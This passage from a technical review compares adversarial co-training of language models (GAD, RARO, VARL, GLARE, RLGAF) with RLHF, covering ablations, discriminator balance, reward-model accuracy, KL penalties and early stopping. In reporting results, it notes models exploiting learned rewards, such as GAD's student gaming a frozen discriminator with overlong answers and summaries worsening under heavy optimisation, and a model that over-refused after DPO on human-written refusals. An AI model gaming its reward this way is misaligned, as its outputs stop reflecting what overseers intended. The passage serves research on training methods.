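| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay of old answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two changes may not matter. The last two removed nearly all of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning, which scored 35.7%.

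Without replay, the policy seemed to cycle through tricks that the critic had forgotten, as in earlier GANs. The critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Without reasoning, the critic also ended up producing only ties, but because it could not tell the answers apart. In both cases the critic was too weak and every answer received the same reward, which left the policy with no training signal.

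Replay did not remove every oscillation. On poetry, the rewards of both roles and the validation score still fluctuated, though the validation score trended upwards overall. Cai and colleagues compare this with discriminators in image GANs that overfit to temporary quirks of the generator.

### Learning from real meetings

Most of these tasks have short answers or a partial check for correctness. *GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training on a task with neither. The model reads the start of a real meeting and a question about what the group will discuss or decide, then writes the next part of the conversation for all the speakers. The data come from 2,207 meetings, including those of city councils and research groups.

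GLARE's discriminator sees the real continuation together with several generated ones and learns to give the real one the highest score:

$$-\log \frac{e^{S(y^+)}}{e^{S(y^+)} + \sum_i e^{S(y_i)}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the real continuation and the $y_i$ are the generated ones. With one generated continuation, this is the Bradley–Terry loss that GAD uses. Like GAD's loss, it doesn't train the discriminator to rank generated continuations against each other.

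Human judges gave GLARE an average win rate of 0.66 for usefulness and 0.70 for human-likeness, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for fine-tuning on the real continuations. The real continuations themselves did best on both. Usefulness improved, but human-likeness improved more, as one would expect from a reward for resembling people. Huang and colleagues say that retraining lets the discriminator respond to newly exploited shortcuts but does not guarantee that it will eliminate them.

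### How the systems stay balanced

All five systems start from models that already write well, which solves much of the problem that made GANs without pretraining fail. They differ in how they prepare the discriminator and keep it useful.

| System | Preparing the discriminator | Limiting or steadying it | Replay of old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One epoch alongside the student | Same size as the student | Not reported |
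| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Fine-tuning on labelled judgements | Short pieces of reasoning, extra reward for matching correctness | Not reported |
| VARL | 20 steps before the generator's first update | No updates at 80% accuracy or above | Half of its generated examples |
| RARO | None reported | Ties, shared model | Half of the critic's comparisons |
| GLARE | Starts from a smaller pretrained model | 3B discriminator for a 7B generator | Not reported |

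One part of VARL's replay holds the most recent answers that passed the check, and the other holds a random sample of all passing answers since training began. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had found no gain from training ScratchGAN against past versions, so replay may matter more for a generator that can learn an exploit within a few hundred steps.

These methods also update the generator cautiously. RARO clips the updates so that, within one round, raising a token's probability above 1.28 times its starting value or lowering it below 0.8 times no longer improves the objective. VARL uses each batch of answers for only one update, so the rewards closely reflect the current generator. RARO and GAD also use a KL penalty, but its coefficient is only 0.001, so it probably stabilizes them less than an RLHF penalty would.

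Some of these measures guard against a discriminator that is too strong. Huang and colleagues chose a smaller discriminator to delay dominance and reduce compute, and VARL's accuracy limit also guards against dominance. GAD's results with larger discriminators are consistent with choosing a smaller one, but no study in this group compared smaller, equal-sized and larger discriminators in one experiment.

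The ablations provide at least as much evidence of the opposite problem, a discriminator that is too weak. GAD gained almost nothing without a warm-up for its discriminator, the Generative Adversarial Reasoner gained little from a critic that had not been fine-tuned, and RARO stalled when its critic could not reason. Cai and colleagues also found that RARO needed more training steps than training with a reward for correct answers, because the critic must learn to distinguish the policy from the expert before its feedback is useful. On DeepMath, they gave the critic's loss eight times the weight of the policy's. Even a pretrained discriminator has to learn to tell good answers from the current generator's, and in these experiments it often needed more help than the generator did.

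## Why RLHF succeeded where language GANs failed

RLHF improved language models using a learned score years before the co-trained systems of 2025 and 2026. Language GANs also trained on a learned score, but the large comparisons showed no convincing advantage over likelihood training. The two methods differ in many ways, so their different results have several plausible explanations.

### What counted as success

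Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Paid labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model still won about 65% of comparisons with the posters' summaries after a correction for length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

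InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Part of that lead comes from supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT also received, so its 73% win rate against a supervised baseline is better evidence for RLHF itself.

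Preference training has since become a common stage in building chat models, often with DPO instead of PPO. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs of answers.

### A stronger starting point

Stiennon and colleagues' models were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens before reinforcement learning, whereas many language GANs were trained only on 10,000 photo captions. A well-pretrained model already writes some good answers, so reinforcement learning only has to make them more frequent.

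However, pretraining did not always prevent discriminator dominance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced RLGAF in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, training GPT-2 against a discriminator with the same architecture. On question answering, the discriminator learned much faster than the generator, which stopped learning once the discriminator classified almost everything it wrote as fake. When they replaced the policy gradient with a continuous approximation to sampling, the generator repeated one token or ended its answer immediately. They had too little computing power to tune the training properly, and their GPT-2 had only 124 million parameters.

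Pretraining also gives the reward model more knowledge of language. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). In 97.2% of cases, it preferred the original summary to a version that swapped the roles of the people in the story. A small convolutional discriminator would probably miss many such differences.

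But a pretrained reward model still uses shortcuts. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model's size was not decisive. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. If the training labels only identify which text is real, a more knowledgeable discriminator can become dominant sooner.

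### Labels for quality instead of origin

In RLHF, labellers rank answers by quality, so the reward model has to learn which of the policy's own answers are better. A discriminator's loss never requires this, because the discriminator is trained only to separate human text from generated text. Stiennon and colleagues included human-written summaries in their comparisons, but a human summary counted as better only if the labeller preferred it.

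*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in DPO, using 10,000 safety-related prompts and six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one version, GPT-4o's answer always counted as better than the model's own. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the two sets of answers. In another version, the model wrote all the answers and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The loss fell slowly, and the trained models gave harmful answers to far fewer jailbreaking prompts than those trained on the first version.

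These versions differ in the source of the answers and the labelling rule. Wang and colleagues also let a reward model choose from a pool of answers by several models, and the results fell in between, so both differences probably matter. All the methods performed about equally well on general benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Preference training may hardly change those abilities.

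Other developers avoid pairs whose answers obviously come from different sources. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes pairing human-written refusals of unsafe requests with the model's own answers. The model then refused too often and forgot earlier training. Refusals written by the model itself did not cause these problems. According to *Icon²* (2025), developers commonly sample both answers from one model with identical settings, because even a different temperature can leave a superficial cue.

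*Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, describes a language GAN that already compared generated texts with each other to make its rewards less sparse, so such comparisons were not new. Origin labels can also work, since GAD and RARO both used them to improve their models.

### Disagreement among labellers

People often disagree about which answer is better, which keeps a reward model from becoming too confident. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

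$$R(y_1) - R(y_2) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The gap that minimizes the loss is about 1 point for $q = 0.73$ and 4.6 points for $q = 0.99$. If the labels always agree, as they do when they record a text's origin, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

Reward models are in fact far from perfect accuracy, and so is agreement between people:

| Study | Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy | Agreement between labellers |
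|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers from its training data | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers outside its training data | 69.6% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | News summaries, 1.3B reward model | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | News summaries, 6.7B reward model | 66.5% | 66.9% |

Some experiments suggest that moderate accuracy is an advantage in a reward model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 models with reward models saved at different stages of their own training. The best T5 models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. The more successful reward models gave more varied scores for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality, the third quality tested.

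This is weak evidence about discriminator dominance. The most accurate reward models reached only 69% to 77% accuracy, the data came from a single question-answering dataset, and other reward models scored the results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* cites more cases where higher accuracy did not produce a better language model, but those cases do not show that noisy labels were the reason.

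Two earlier results count against label noise as the main explanation. GAN discriminators were only 62% to 82% accurate on single sentences, so the GANs struggled even without near-perfect discriminators. (The percentages are only roughly comparable, because classifying one text and choosing between two are different tasks.) Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled answers without random disagreement, and training on those labels still improved the policy at first.

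### A frozen target and a KL penalty

Freezing the reward model turns adversarial training into an ordinary optimisation problem. The reward model can't learn to reject everything the policy writes, and the two networks can't cycle as each adapts to the other. But freezing also makes the reward model easier to exploit. GAD's frozen discriminator did worse than its co-trained one because the student soon exploited it with overlong answers.

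Some RLHF projects also update the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining their models on all the data so far. Ouyang and colleagues included in their comparison data some answers from policies already trained with PPO. Retraining could therefore correct some of the reward model's mistakes, but only between training runs.

Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus that discourages collapse and keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model has seen. Their experiments give the clearest evidence that staying close to the starting model matters. When they varied the penalty's strength, light optimisation improved the summaries and heavy optimisation made them worse.

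But the penalty in their main runs, with $\beta = 0.05$, was too weak to prevent collapse by itself. By the formula for the best generator, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a summary's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If training had reached that optimum, almost every post would have had a single possible summary. The runs ended after a million sampled summaries, so limited training probably also helped prevent collapse.

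### Optimisers, batches and prompts

PPO limits how much each update changes the policy. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict rewards, which served as a baseline. Keeping it separate prevented its updates from damaging the pretrained policy. Their batches held 512 summaries for the smaller model and 256 for the larger one.

ScratchGAN used batches at least as large as those in RLHF, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues list them as a key ingredient. Even so, it remained doubtful whether ScratchGAN outperformed likelihood training. RLHF also does not depend on PPO, since developers also use RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

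Many language GANs wrote sentences without a prompt, so all their variety had to come from the generator. In RLHF, much of the variety comes from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in the PPO stage, so even a policy with one fixed answer per prompt could produce thousands of different texts. Prompts also make answers easier to compare, because answers to the same prompt can be judged on the same task.

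However, prompts alone did not make language GANs succeed. SeqGAN still produced repetitive dialogue, and when Scialom and colleagues trained a pretrained model with an ordinary GAN, it became worse at summarisation and question generation.

### A different yardstick

Researchers judged language GANs by how well they matched a whole distribution of text, but judged RLHF by how often people preferred a single answer. A generator that drops half of all good answers matches the distribution badly, but it can still produce answers that people usually prefer. In their final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0, so each model produced one summary per post and its variety could not affect the result.

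Some GANs would have looked successful by this standard. FM-GAN beat likelihood training in human ratings of single sentences, but lost its advantage in the temperature sweep, which let the likelihood-trained model also trade variety for quality.

Stiennon and colleagues' result is harder to explain in this way. They sampled the supervised models at temperature 0 too, which they had found worked better than higher temperatures, and RLHF still did clearly better. The evaluation method explains why a loss of diversity did not count against RLHF, but not why people preferred its summaries to the supervised model's most probable ones.

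### Which differences have been tested separately

Most of these explanations have some experimental support, but from experiments with different models and goals.

| Difference | Closest controlled test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator | GAD without generator warm-up | Smaller gain |
| Pretrained reward model | Larger reward models (Stiennon and colleagues) | 1.8 points more accurate per doubling |
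| Quality labels | DPO on differently labelled pairs | Safer answers, same general performance |
| Noisy labels | Less accurate reward models | Better small T5 models |
| Frozen target | GAD with a frozen discriminator | Exploited after about 300 steps |
| KL penalty | PPO with different penalties | Too much optimisation made summaries worse |
| Larger batches | ScratchGAN's ablation | Largest improvement |
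| Prompts | None | – |

Several of these tests only approximate the difference in question. For instance, GAD's student could already answer questions without the warm-up, and a larger reward model is not the same as a pretrained one. None of the tests adds RLHF's features one at a time to a failing language GAN.

Systems that train a discriminator alongside the generator come closest to a controlled comparison of RLHF and language GANs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* introduces one such system, generative adversarial distillation (GAD). GAD has much in common with RLHF, including a pretrained generator and judge, prompts, a modern policy gradient and a KL penalty. But as in a GAN, the judge is trained on labels for where each text came from, and it keeps changing as the generator trains. GAD's success suggests that these two GAN features don't necessarily cause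 failure when the rest of the system resembles RLHF.

GAD is not a clean control because it also changes other things. Its students were already instruction-tuned, and its "real" text came from GPT-5-Chat instead of ordinary writers, so imitating that text was a way to give better answers. The experiment also had no RLHF version for comparison. VARL is further from a control because it adds a separate reward for correctness or quality.

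Zhang and colleagues compared RLGAF directly with RLHF, using 1.4-billion-parameter models. They scored answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad and added up the changes from the original model's scores. On a scale from −60 to 60, the totals ranged from −1 to 5 for RLGAF and from −5 to 1 for RLHF. This comparison can't establish which method is better, because the differences were small, there were only three raters, and RLHF used a ready-made reward model.

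### Stopping before the failures dominate

RLHF may have succeeded only because training stopped before the failures of language GANs took over. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised heavily against their reward model, its predictions eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Chen, Zhu and colleagues interrupted training whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point. Overoptimisation and the loss of diversity described earlier also fit this view, as does the weak KL penalty in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs.

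Early stopping explains how RLHF avoids the worst outcomes, but not why the policy improves before that point. The best GANs also stayed close to their pretrained models, but did not convincingly improve on them. One likely reason RLHF does better is that it adds new information. A GAN's discriminator learns from the same real sentences that likelihood training already uses, while Stiennon and colleagues added about 65,000 human comparisons.

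Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the expense kept Stiennon and colleagues from giving the supervised model an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from the additional human work.
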